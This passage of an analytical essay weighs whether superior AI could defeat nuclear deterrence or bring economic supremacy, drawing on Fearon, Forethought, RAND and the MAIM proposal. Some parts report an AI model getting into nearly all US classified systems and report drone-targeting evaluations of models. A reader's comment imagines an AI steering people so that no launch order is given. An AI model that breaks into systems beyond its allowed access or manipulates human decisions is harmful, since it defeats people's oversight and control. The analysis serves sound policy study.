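Before nuclear weapons existed, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army to be able to devastate its population. Fearon, drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling, argues that nuclear weapons make this unnecessary. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. America has thousands more warheads but has not been able to force North Korea to stop developing its own. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter most, and a confrontation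 between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

To overcome nuclear deterrence, AI would have to help a state destroy nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon thinks both are unlikely against a country that has taken care to protect its forces.

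Even if he is right, the leader could win important wars without being able to dominate the world. Most countries have no nuclear weapons and depend on their own armies or on a nuclear ally. Nuclear powers can also lose territory they do not value enough to risk their cities for. Fearon accepts that better AI could help an attacker seize territory in such cases, and gives a Chinese attack on Taiwan as an example.

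### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

States protect their ability to retaliate (their second-strike capability) by hiding or moving some of their weapons. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads, and destroy them all at about the same time. AI could help by combining readings from many instruments into one picture, a process called sensor fusion. But it can only analyse data that sensors collect, so the attacker would need sensors across the oceans and on or above enemy territory. The attacker would also have to keep weapons within reach of every target.

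The attack would have to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The attacker would destroy all 100 only 37% of the time. Raising the chance for each launcher to 99.9% raises the chance of destroying them all to 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten risk of nuclear retaliation. Real failures would not be independent, since one faulty assumption could leave dozens of launchers intact. Fearon adds that nobody could test the whole operation in advance, so even a superintelligence would struggle to estimate its odds.

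Defenders can make the search harder with decoys, and AI could help them design better ones. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. Fearon credits this idea to his colleague Andrew Lim. Rendall and colleagues cite work by James Johnson suggesting that advanced AI could make nuclear weapons more survivable in some respects.

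Edward Geist goes further than Fearon in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). According to Fearon, Geist uses results from theoretical computer science to argue that no computer could solve the sensor-fusion problems involved in a disarming strike. An attacker might use approximate answers instead, but even a good one could miss a few submarines, each of which can destroy many cities.

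Current models are good at working out locations from limited evidence. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes a test in which models had to locate 6,000 photographs from social media without the internet or other tools. Claude Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 kilometres. The best human players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing where a street scene is, had a median error of 151 kilometres in a similar but not identical task. Anthropic notes that its tests do not closely reproduce pinpointing a battlefield target in near-real time. The crew of a mobile launcher also tries to avoid leaving clues, unlike most people who post photographs on social media.

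### Near-perfect missile defence

Situational Awareness argues that defences can work, citing an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders reportedly intercepted 99% of about 300 missiles. That was an excellent result against conventional explosives, but the remaining 1% is about three missiles, which could destroy three cities if they carried nuclear warheads. Against 1,000 warheads, the same success rate would let ten through.

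AI would have to tell real warheads from decoys and predict their paths within minutes. The defender would also need a vast system of radars, satellites and interceptors, most of it impossible to hide during construction. Rivals would have time to respond before it was finished, unless automated factories could build it very quickly.

Fearon thinks they would have many good options. They could build hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel partway round the Earth in orbit, and make both change course at random. They could add cheap decoys, or avoid the missile shield by smuggling small bombs into the country or sending undersea drones into its ports. He points out that drug smugglers get past expensive border controls, and that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields.

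Russia has already reacted in this way to American missile defence. Fearon cites its development of Poseidon, an uncrewed, long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo that may be designed to wait on the seabed. Better defences could therefore lead rivals to build weapons that are harder to monitor, leaving the leader no safer.

### Disabling command systems by cyberattack

If a government cannot send a launch order, its missiles are useless even if they survive. An attacker would have to get into the enemy's command system unnoticed, then block every route by which an order could reach the forces. The disruption would probably be temporary, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications returned. It could instead sabotage the weapons themselves, which might take much longer to repair than the command system.

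The most obvious defence is an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks. States can also encrypt radio messages and distribute codes on paper. In an emergency, they could program missiles before launch to need no further contact, though Fearon warns that this would be dangerous.

Air gaps can fail. The Stuxnet virus, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges around 2010, reached computers that had no internet connection, probably on USB drives. The officials who run a nuclear system are another possible weak point. Fearon admits that he does not know what could be done against an AI able to brainwash or blackmail them, though he considers such powers fanciful.

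Finding flaws in software is one of the things current AI does best. Anthropic reports that the Firefox team, with help from Claude Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Attackers could use the same capability, since they look for the same bugs as defenders. A country with sole access to such a model could repair its own systems while looking for flaws in everyone else's.

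A more alarming claim concerns Anthropic's later model, Claude Mythos 5. Statement's *Claude Mythos Reportedly Broke Into Nearly All US Classified Systems* reports that Senator Mark Warner said in June 2026 that the director of the National Security Agency had told him the model got into almost all of America's classified systems within hours. This is a second-hand account of a private conversation, and it does not establish what access the model started with, whether anyone was trying to stop it, or whether the systems included those that control nuclear weapons. But if it is roughly accurate, secret networks are much less secure than Fearon's argument requires, and governments would have to do a lot of work before they could rely on air gaps.

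Developers and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute also test models on simulated computer networks. These tests can show whether a model can plan and complete a long attack without human help. They are weaker evidence about war, where defenders would try to remove the intruder. The attacker would also have to keep its access until the day of the attack, despite software updates and equipment changes. A model that takes over a simulated network may therefore be very useful for spying or disruption but still unable to silence a nuclear command system.

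Cyberattacks could have a larger effect on conventional war. Fearon suggests that if both sides have strong AI, neither can be sure its own systems will work, so both may hesitate to start a complicated operation. If only one side can remove intruders from its own networks and disable the enemy's, it could briefly have a great advantage, though he does not know whether that is realistic.

### Mass autonomous weapons

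AI could control far more drones than a country has pilots to fly, and could keep them flying when jamming cuts the link to an operator. To get that advantage, an army needs software that recognises and follows its targets, and factories that can make drones faster than the enemy destroys them.

Anthropic tested whether models could write this kind of software. In a simulation, a small drone started about 100 metres above the ground and 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle, which it had 90 seconds to hit. The drone had a camera but no satellite navigation. The model wrote the drone's flight code, received the results of each launch and revised the code before the next one. Each model had 60 launches in each of nine settings.

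| Setting | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, brightly coloured car | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Car moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Car in low-contrast colours | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, did much worse than the best American models. But dull paint defeated almost all of them, and none could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or had decoys around it. Anthropic also acknowledges that nothing can replace tests on real hardware. However, each model had only 12 launches to improve its code, while a real weapons programme could run many more and also use human engineers.

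An early lead in drones can win territory. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold off Russia. Once both sides have advanced AI, he expects the technology to favour the defender, because attackers must cross open ground, where better sensors and more accurate weapons can find and hit them. A side with vastly more drones might still overwhelm the defence, so the balance also depends on industrial output.

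Using drones against nuclear forces would be harder. The mouse-sized drones that Aschenbrenner describes would need enough power to travel long distances and a way to damage a heavy launcher or a sealed silo. They would be of little use against submerged submarines.

### Weapons nobody has invented yet

Some proposed weapons extend existing science. For example, Aschenbrenner suggests that AI could design a disease that kills only members of one ethnic group. Fearon thinks human genetic variation and the complexity of the immune system could make this difficult, though he does not rule it out. He worries more about individuals and small groups using biological weapons than about governments doing so, because governments have to fear retaliation and infecting their own people.

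Weapons based on unknown science are harder to assess. Rendall and colleagues quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who wrote in 2024 that a superintelligence would have the powers people have traditionally ascribed to "gods and God". Rendall and colleagues add that people asking whether it could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas asking how humans could defeat them. On this view, Fearon's list of countermeasures shows only that he cannot think of a way round them.

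Fearon answers this kind of objection in a chapter published after Deudney and Singh wrote. He compares it to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. He argues that if AI could do anything physics allows, no defence would be possible and there would be nothing useful to say about policy. Racing to build it would not make sense either, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers.

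He also suggests some limits that would apply to any intelligence. If a general chooses a route by tossing a coin in private, an AI cannot know the route until the general gives the order. It cannot predict the exact outcome of a war either, because that depends on many small events it cannot observe.

In a comment on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a reader objects that an intelligent agent can control a system without predicting it. A good pinball player can't forecast where the ball will be in a minute, but can keep it out of the parts of the table where it becomes uncontrollable. Similarly, an AI might prevent a nuclear launch without predicting every decision, if it could steer events so that no one gave the order. The AI would need a way to influence the people or machines involved, as the pinball player needs flippers. Submarine crews who are out of contact for weeks would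 be hard to influence.

The comparison with gods is a good reason to be less confident in Fearon's conclusion, but it gives little support to Aschenbrenner's. If people cannot judge what a superintelligence could do, they cannot know that it would defeat a nuclear deterrent. A leader considering a first strike would have the same problem, because even if an AI said the strike was certain to work, the leader could not check this before risking millions of lives.

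### Why fear of a disarming strike matters

In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, even if they are wrong. Suppose one country thinks its rival's AI may soon be able to find most of its missiles. In a crisis, it may decide to launch at the first sign of an attack, because any missiles it holds back could be destroyed. The rival sees the missiles being readied and has a reason to strike first. This can happen even if the AI could never have found the missiles.

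Fearon thinks a government is unlikely to calmly plan a nuclear first strike because AI has improved the odds of success. He worries more about a crisis in which two governments each expect the other to strike first. Rendall and colleagues agree that unjustified fears could make states quick to strike.

AI adds to this danger because outsiders cannot count it the way they count missiles or aircraft. Rendall and colleagues point out that cyberattacks could disable a country's forces without its knowledge, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. A weaker state might also let machines decide when to launch. The Soviet Union automated part of that decision with its "dead hand" system, which was built to retaliate even if an attack killed the country's leaders.

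Some protective measures, such as hiding submarines well, reduce the danger because they let a country wait. Putting missiles on high alert increases it. The same fear could also lead a state to attack a rival's AI projects long before any weapon was ready.

### How quickly armed forces could use new AI

In its *2028* paper, Anthropic claimed that a government could deploy a new AI capability in "weeks, not years". It was writing about China's armed forces, and its examples were autonomous targeting, finding software vulnerabilities and coordinating drone swarms. The claim supports Anthropic's case for tighter export controls, since even a brief Chinese lead would be dangerous if China could use it immediately.

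The security news site The Cipher Brief takes the opposite view. It says that armed forces need years to absorb AI, so a lead of three to six months over China is almost meaningless militarily. It offers no measurements to support this, and some of the experts it quotes work for security companies. One of them, Aaron Estes of Binary Defense, says that most military AI projects get stuck between a working prototype and a system that soldiers trust. The projects need clean data, clear rules about who may use the systems, and connections to older equipment. Many also need an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut.

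Some evidence suggests that militaries can adopt AI software quickly. A Pentagon official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Anthropic says American defence and intelligence agencies use Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other tasks. Axios' *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China* (2026) reports that American forces used the company's tools in operations in Venezuela and Iran. But none of these accounts measures how much better the forces fought because of the models, or how long they took to change their methods after installing them.

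Both claims can be true, because the time depends on what has to change. An agency that already has hackers and computers could use a better model to look for software weaknesses within weeks. A drone force could adopt new guidance software as quickly if its drones could run it. Fearon argues that new weapons will almost always take longer, because people have to engineer them, build the factories and train to use them. Mitre adds that being able to adopt a technology has historically mattered more than inventing it. Britain was the first country to use tanks, in 1916, but Germany used them far more effectively in 1940.

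A lead of 12 to 24 months would therefore be most useful in cyber operations and in improving weapons that the coalition already has. Ocean-wide sensor networks and missile shields would normally take much longer to build than the lead would last. To finish them in time, the coalition would need AI that sped up construction and manufacturing as much as it sped up research.

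## Whether superior AI would bring economic supremacy

AI that sped up construction and manufacturing could help a coalition build missile shields, and it could also make the coalition's economy grow much faster than everyone else's. The coalition could then eventually produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anybody. The White House, in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asks whether AI could bring a second Great Divergence, like the one in which industrialising Western Europe pulled far ahead of China and most of the world. It leaves the question open and reports only what it can measure today. Other researchers have used models to try to answer the question.

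### From automated research to factories that build factories

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect an intelligence explosion to set off a "technology explosion", in which AI speeds up science and engineering. They expect an "industrial explosion" to follow, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories.

For the technology explosion, they apply Jones's equation to the whole economy. They set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, so if the number of researchers grows 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year. At these values, fitting a century of progress into ten years requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. Even in their cautious scenario, where training runs stop growing and AI does not speed up its own development, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches the human total, or about ten-million-fold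 in a decade.

Much research also needs laboratories, and a drug trial cannot run faster than its patients respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by supposing that a century of progress would take a 10,000-fold increase in research effort, and they still think that much progress is more likely than not within a decade. But they guess at how large the allowance should be, and they assume that extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu could not establish whether it can, even in AI research. Fields in which nothing can substitute for experiments would progress only as fast as their equipment allowed.

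The industrial explosion depends on replacing human labour. Today a country that keeps building machines soon runs out of people to operate them. If AI can control dexterous robots, machines can make the robots that operate them. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, an automated factory takes two years to build a copy of itself, and three-quarters of all factories are making copies. The stock of factories then doubles about every two and a half years. They think the eventual pace could be much faster, since fruit flies, which are in a sense complicated machines, can double their total mass in under a week.

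*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes a more detailed estimate from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, replaced the workers with robots and chips and calculated the fastest that such an economy could grow. Its output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years if he allows for construction time. If it reinvests only half its output, it doubles every 20 months. He assumes that production methods stay as they were in 2017, with no new science.

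The boom would start more slowly, because the world has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again. The model also has robot production rising from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years, which looks ambitious. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot output has doubled about every three years. A shortage of high-precision reducers, the gears that give robot joints their accuracy, currently limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That is 30 times present output but far below what Binder expects, so suppliers would first have to build new factories.

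### The arithmetic of outgrowing the world

Suppose a coalition produces 26% of world output, roughly the American share today, and its economy grows 30% a year while the rest of the world's grows 3%. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses 30% a year as the threshold for "explosive" growth of the whole world economy.

The coalition starts with 26% of world output, or 0.35 times as much as everyone else produces. To reach 90%, it must produce nine times as much as everyone else, so the ratio has to rise about 26-fold. If the coalition grows 30% a year and everyone else grows 3%, the ratio is multiplied by 1.26 (1.30/1.03) each year, and the rise takes about 14 years. If the coalition grows 100% a year instead, the yearly multiple is 1.94 and the rise takes about five years.

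The coalition's starting size matters less than one might expect. Even if it began with half of world output, it would still need about nine years at 30% growth, or a little over three at 100%. The assumption that the rest of the world stays at 3% the whole time matters most. If the others instead copied the coalition's methods after a delay and then grew just as fast, the coalition's share would stop rising once they did.

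| Delay before the others catch up in growth | Coalition's final share if it grows 30% a year | Final share if it grows 100% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 31% | 41% |
| 2 years | 36% | 57% |
| 5 years | 53% | 91% |

A two-year delay, equal to the longest lead in Anthropic's *2028* paper, therefore leaves the coalition well short of 90% of world output, even if its economy doubles every year. Partial imitation also greatly slows the coalition's gains. If the others grow 20% a year while the coalition grows 30%, the coalition takes about 40 years to reach 90%.

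### Trade, imitation and natural resources

The leader could keep widening its lead even after others adopted its technology, if larger economies grew faster than smaller ones. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, the research group where MacAskill works, argues that a larger economy can grow at a higher percentage rate once output can buy more labour in the form of robots and AI.

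For example, two blocs might start with 60% and 40% of world output and grow at 6% and 4% a year, with each bloc's growth rate rising in proportion to its output. The larger bloc would have 69% of output after ten years, 86% after 15 and 93% after 16. This is the hyperbolic growth that Ord doubts could last for long, and most of the divergence comes just before the larger bloc's output would become infinite. If growth levelled off earlier, the larger bloc's share would level off too.

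Countries that trade share in each other's growth, so whether a country can outgrow the rest of the world depends on the size of its trading bloc. A bloc needs more than half of world output to do this. The United States produces about a quarter, so it could not outgrow the other countries if they traded among themselves. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, and Forethought thinks the United States might reach that share alone through its lead in AI.

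Cutting off everyone else would hurt such a bloc too. No country can make advanced chips without foreign suppliers, so a sudden break in trade could shrink output everywhere. Forethought considers gradual separation more plausible, and thinks a bloc might accept a temporary loss if its economy would soon be doubling every year. The members would also have to trust one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology might hold the bloc together.

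Forethought considers imitation the hardest objection to answer. During the twentieth century, Japan and China grew much faster than the United States because they could adopt technology that others had already invented. Selling AI abroad could help other countries catch up in the same way. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American companies would have a strong incentive to sell AI services to foreign manufacturers. German workers, for example, would then learn from American AI how to make advanced robots in their own factories. The US government could ban these sales, but American companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese firms.

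Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks this would most likely involve the United States and its allies forming a bloc and extending today's chip controls against authoritarian states. This would be easier than the United States acting alone, because the bloc would include Germany's factories.

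A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks to fall sharply once AI does the research, because no people would know the important secrets and no human spy could join the staff. This might protect research methods, but foreign buyers could still take apart any robot or chip they bought.

A country with a temporary economic lead could make it permanent by claiming natural resources first. An economy that reaches the limits of technology stops growing, and its rivals eventually catch up. But Forethought points out that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a leader that had already claimed most of the solar system's resources would stay ahead. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of those resources. If it couldn't, expanding into space would preserve its lead without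 increasing it.

### When a lead compounds

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, models the contest between a leader's growing lead in AI and a follower's imitation. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their hardware. Imitation narrows these gaps, but they can also grow, because wider use produces data that improve the AI, better AI encourages wider use, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

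A lead can therefore grow even without an intelligence explosion. Suppose the gaps in quality and use would each close at a rate of 20% a year if nothing else happened. In Sytsma's model, the lead grows if the product of the two feedbacks between quality and use exceeds 0.2 times 0.2, or 0.04. Two feedbacks of 0.25 would be enough if hardware were plentiful.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen input values. About 80% produced a growing gap between the leader and the follower, and in about half of all runs the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. These figures reflect his choice of inputs and don't estimate the probability of dominance. One input determines whether a lead in AI quality reinforces itself. He drew it uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so over 60% of the runs should contain an intelligence explosion by assumption. Those runs account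 for 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Only 82 runs reached a hundredfold gap without an intelligence explosion, nearly all of them because the leader kept putting its income into hardware.

He also simulated a follower that tries to restrict the leader's hardware and slow its research once the leader's income is five times its own. A medium-strength effort prevented the hundredfold gap in 68% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6% of the runs with one. The model leaves out alliances and political responses, and it assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that everyone can deploy it reliably.

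### The case for slow diffusion

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the idea that AI will soon be used throughout the economy. They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change the world. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Methods can improve within months, but firms still have to change their routines, retrain staff and satisfy regulators.

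Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their plants around many small motors. They add that some products improve only through real-world experience. Developers of self-driving cars, for instance, needed years of cautious road testing.

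The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies similar reasoning to history in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He found that economic leadership went to the countries that most widely spread general-purpose technologies, those with uses across the whole economy, and not to those that dominated the newest industries, as a common theory holds. In the late nineteenth century, Germany excelled in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy because it had plenty of ordinary mechanical engineers to spread machine tools and mechanised production through many industries. A century later, Japan led in parts of the electronics industry but failed to overtake the United States, where firms adopted computers more widely.

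*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a state would gain power from AGI only by applying it to valuable tasks at a competitive cost, and that this might sometimes be unworkable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some economists also point to physical limits, since power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build.

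The main reply is that AGI could do much of the adoption work itself. A factory owner who bought electric motors also had to find people who understood them. An AI as capable as a skilled employee could read the company's manuals, rewrite its software and ask colleagues how things work. Binder therefore expects AGI to spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains. He concedes that some tasks may be hard to automate. But if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

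AI could install itself, which no earlier technology could do, and this is a good reason not to apply Ding's history mechanically. This argument is more convincing for software than for work that needs permits or legal responsibility. An AI can redesign a power station overnight, but the work would still need planning permission. Binder answers that places with permissive rules would attract the investment and become much richer, which would put pressure on the rest.

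If he is right about diffusion, though, supremacy becomes harder to achieve. AI that can install itself in a factory in Ohio can also install itself in one in Shenzhen once somebody there has a copy. To outgrow the rest of the world, a coalition needs AI to spread quickly at home and slowly abroad, but whatever makes AI easy to adopt speeds its spread in both places.

### Adoption and output so far

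Binder reports that people have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet. This counts against the slowest forecasts of diffusion. But adoption figures can count a company that uses AI to draft emails the same as one that has reorganised production around AI, so they are weak evidence about output.

The productivity evidence comes mostly from software, as in METR's survey of technical workers. Physical production has barely begun to change in the way an industrial explosion requires. Epoch AI's figures imply that manufacturers make only about 17,000 humanoid robots a year. Investment is large but far below wartime levels. Sytsma puts world spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 at about $410 billion a year, or 0.4% of world output. In his most extreme scenario, countries put 10% of their output into AI hardware.

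Forecasts of growth differ partly because they concern different kinds of AI. Binder criticises a Nobel laureate's widely cited estimate, that AI will add about 1% to American output over a decade, for essentially assuming that AI keeps its 2023 abilities. Binder's own forecast begins only when AI can do the work people do. He says that current systems are not close to this, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. Slow growth in 2026 is therefore compatible with his forecast, and rapid adoption of chatbots does little to confirm it.

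### Why an industrial expansion could favour China

An industrial explosion would start from existing factories, machine tools and power stations, and China is the world's largest manufacturer. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), China has responded to its shortage of advanced chips by spreading cheap open-weight models that are close to the frontier. It is also becoming where companies assemble robots and other "physical AI", and it dominates the supply of magnets and batteries. American robot makers could therefore depend on Chinese parts even if they had the best models.

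Electricity may matter even more, because it is one of the slower things to expand in Binder's model, and China has been adding capacity on the enormous scale Aschenbrenner described.

A large industrial base can cancel out a lead in AI. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. This holds only if both sides start at the same size. If China began with twice the relevant industry, that would offset one year of the lead, and four times as much would offset both years.

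China might also grow faster once it started. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that authoritarian governments could reinvest more of their output and more readily ignore environmental rules, which might shift power decisively away from democracies. By Binder's figures, an economy that reinvested everything would grow about 32-fold in five years, while one that reinvested half would grow eightfold. Davidson and MacAskill discuss in *When will AI transform the physical world?* whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still become industrially dominant.

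China's advantage is smaller against a coalition, which could include Germany, Japan and South Korea, all major manufacturers. Ding has also argued that China has been worse at spreading new technology through its economy than its record of invention suggests. Rhodium Group describes cheap models in wide use, which is some evidence that this is changing, at least for AI.

Whether superior AI would bring economic supremacy depends largely on how good an AI has to be to run a factory. If models slightly behind the frontier can do it, China could begin its own expansion soon after the coalition, with more machinery to start from. If only the best models can, or if China has too few chips to run suitable models in large numbers, its factories will have to rely on human workers for longer.

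## What rivals could do before a lead becomes decisive

The more certain a coalition's victory looks, the more reason its rivals have to stop it. Attacking American data centres would make no sense to Chinese leaders who thought AI would bring the United States somewhat better weapons and faster growth, but it might look like the safer choice if they thought AI would leave their government at America's mercy within a year. They would also have to act early, because a finished superintelligence might be able to block the attack.

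Governments have faced similar choices before, and in two cases that Hendrycks and colleagues recall, they did not attack. Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this danger could itself keep the peace. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, no state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Rivals have a reason to do so whether or not they think the state can control its superintelligence.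 If it can, it can dominate them, and if it can't, they are in danger along with everyone else.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder with five levels.

1. Spies read AI developers' messages and get into their phones and offices.
2. Saboteurs work in secret. They steal model weights, spoil training runs, or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them, and delete code.
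4. Armed forces strike data centres or power plants.
5. The conflict widens to attacks on many data centres, or to threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They expect physical strikes will probably be unnecessary, because the lower levels of escalation offer so many options. Training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so a company might mistake sabotage for bad luck. They also say that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to read most AI companies' internal messages.

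In their view, MAIM already describes the situation between the AI powers, because nobody can protect a large data centre. One above ground has no defence against hypersonic missiles. Building it underground would take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

The standoff would stay stable only if each side knew roughly what the other was building, could disable it, and understood how the other would respond to each escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that might have tempted one side to strike first. They also want data centres built far from cities, controls that keep chips away from reckless governments, and inspections that distinguish ordinary AI services from dangerous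 projects. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and, to protect a site's secrets, report only whether it complies. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a temporary period in which states must accept more transparency to get better AI.

Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which argues for MAIM, suggests that Washington might threaten Chinese data centres with cyberattacks if China were about to gain a monopoly, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might do the same to the United States.

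### Could a rival see the danger and agree on a red line?

An intelligence explosion has no signal equivalent to a missile launch, which radar and satellites can detect within minutes. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state might hide its data centres or spread the work over many small ones. Even if the state built everything in the open, a rival might not be able to tell how dangerous the resulting AI was. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the MAIM proposal assumes.

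Working from public data, Cunningham and colleagues could not rule out that the feedback loop of recursive self-improvement was already close to sustaining itself. A foreign intelligence service would face the same uncertainty unless it had stolen the laboratories' internal figures, and even those might not resolve it.

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that states could agree on a red line. AI improves in small steps, so a country could approach superintelligence without taking any single step that seemed worth a war, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. A commenter on their article, who writes as one of the proposal's authors, replies that thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research would be a red line. Crossing it would probably take months, during which rivals could notice and interfere. States could add more lines later through official and unofficial talks.

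Full automation of AI research is a clearer red line than most, but it may come too late. In Tadepalli's model, research could speed up at least tenfold while people still did a tenth of the tasks. A rival that waited for full automation could therefore act only after most of the acceleration had happened. A rival that drew the line at 50% would have to know what share of another country's secret research AI was doing, which even the companies themselves find hard to measure.

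### Would sabotage buy enough time?

Nuclear retaliation would almost certainly devastate its target, but sabotage of an AI project may cause only a delay. Wildeford and Delaney note that companies can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr reach a similar conclusion about physical attacks in a 2025 RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr summarises their argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

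Jones's equation gives a rough idea of how much damage an attack would have to do. Suppose AI does the leader's research and λ, the exponent that allows for duplicated effort, is 0.6. Destroying half the leader's chips would slow algorithmic research to about two-thirds of its former speed (0.5^0.6 ≈ 0.66), and destroying 90% would slow it to about a quarter. The slowdown would be worse if research also needed a fixed amount of compute for experiments. But a leader with ten times its rival's compute could lose half its compute and still have five times as much as the rival.

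The length of the delay matters only relative to the lead. If a country is six months ahead and sabotage sets it back three, it is still three months ahead and now expects another attack. The rival would have to keep the sabotage going or use the extra time to catch up. Another defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, counts the theft of model weights as sabotage because it narrows the gap, even though it destroys nothing. But theft doesn't slow the spread of dangerous AI, and slowing that spread is half the purpose of MAIM.

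Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could then prevent the attack. Deterrence would fail when it was most needed, and each side would have a reason to hurry.

### Would anyone believe the threat?

An attack on a nuclear power's most valuable industry could start a nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear policy review, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might decide that the certainty of war was worse than the risk of American domination. If Washington expected them to think that way, it would treat their threats as bluffs and carry on.

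The leader could make the threat even less believable by promising massive retaliation. The second commenter finds this plausible and calls it "effective hardening", since it protects data centres without burying them, but considers it destabilising. He also says that some critics have misread MAIM. In his account, it does not depend on one country's AI attacking another's, so the difficulty of tracing attacks by AI systems is irrelevant, and a state whose own project has been sabotaged can still sabotage its rival's.

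Mazarr has a more basic objection to the nuclear comparison. Peace in the Cold War rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, and a government that did nothing was safe. Under MAIM, governments would have to attack first, based on uncertain intelligence about a laboratory. Rehman and colleagues feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

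These objections apply most strongly to the upper levels of the ladder. Spying and quiet sabotage are believable because states already do both, as Stuxnet showed, and because the victim may not be sure that anything happened. But quiet sabotage is unlikely to stop a rich and determined coalition for long. An open attack on its data centres and power stations might, but the threat of one is much less believable. MAIM therefore looks more plausible as a way for rivals to keep slowing the leader than as a way to stop it from building superintelligence.

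### How likely is a preventive attack?

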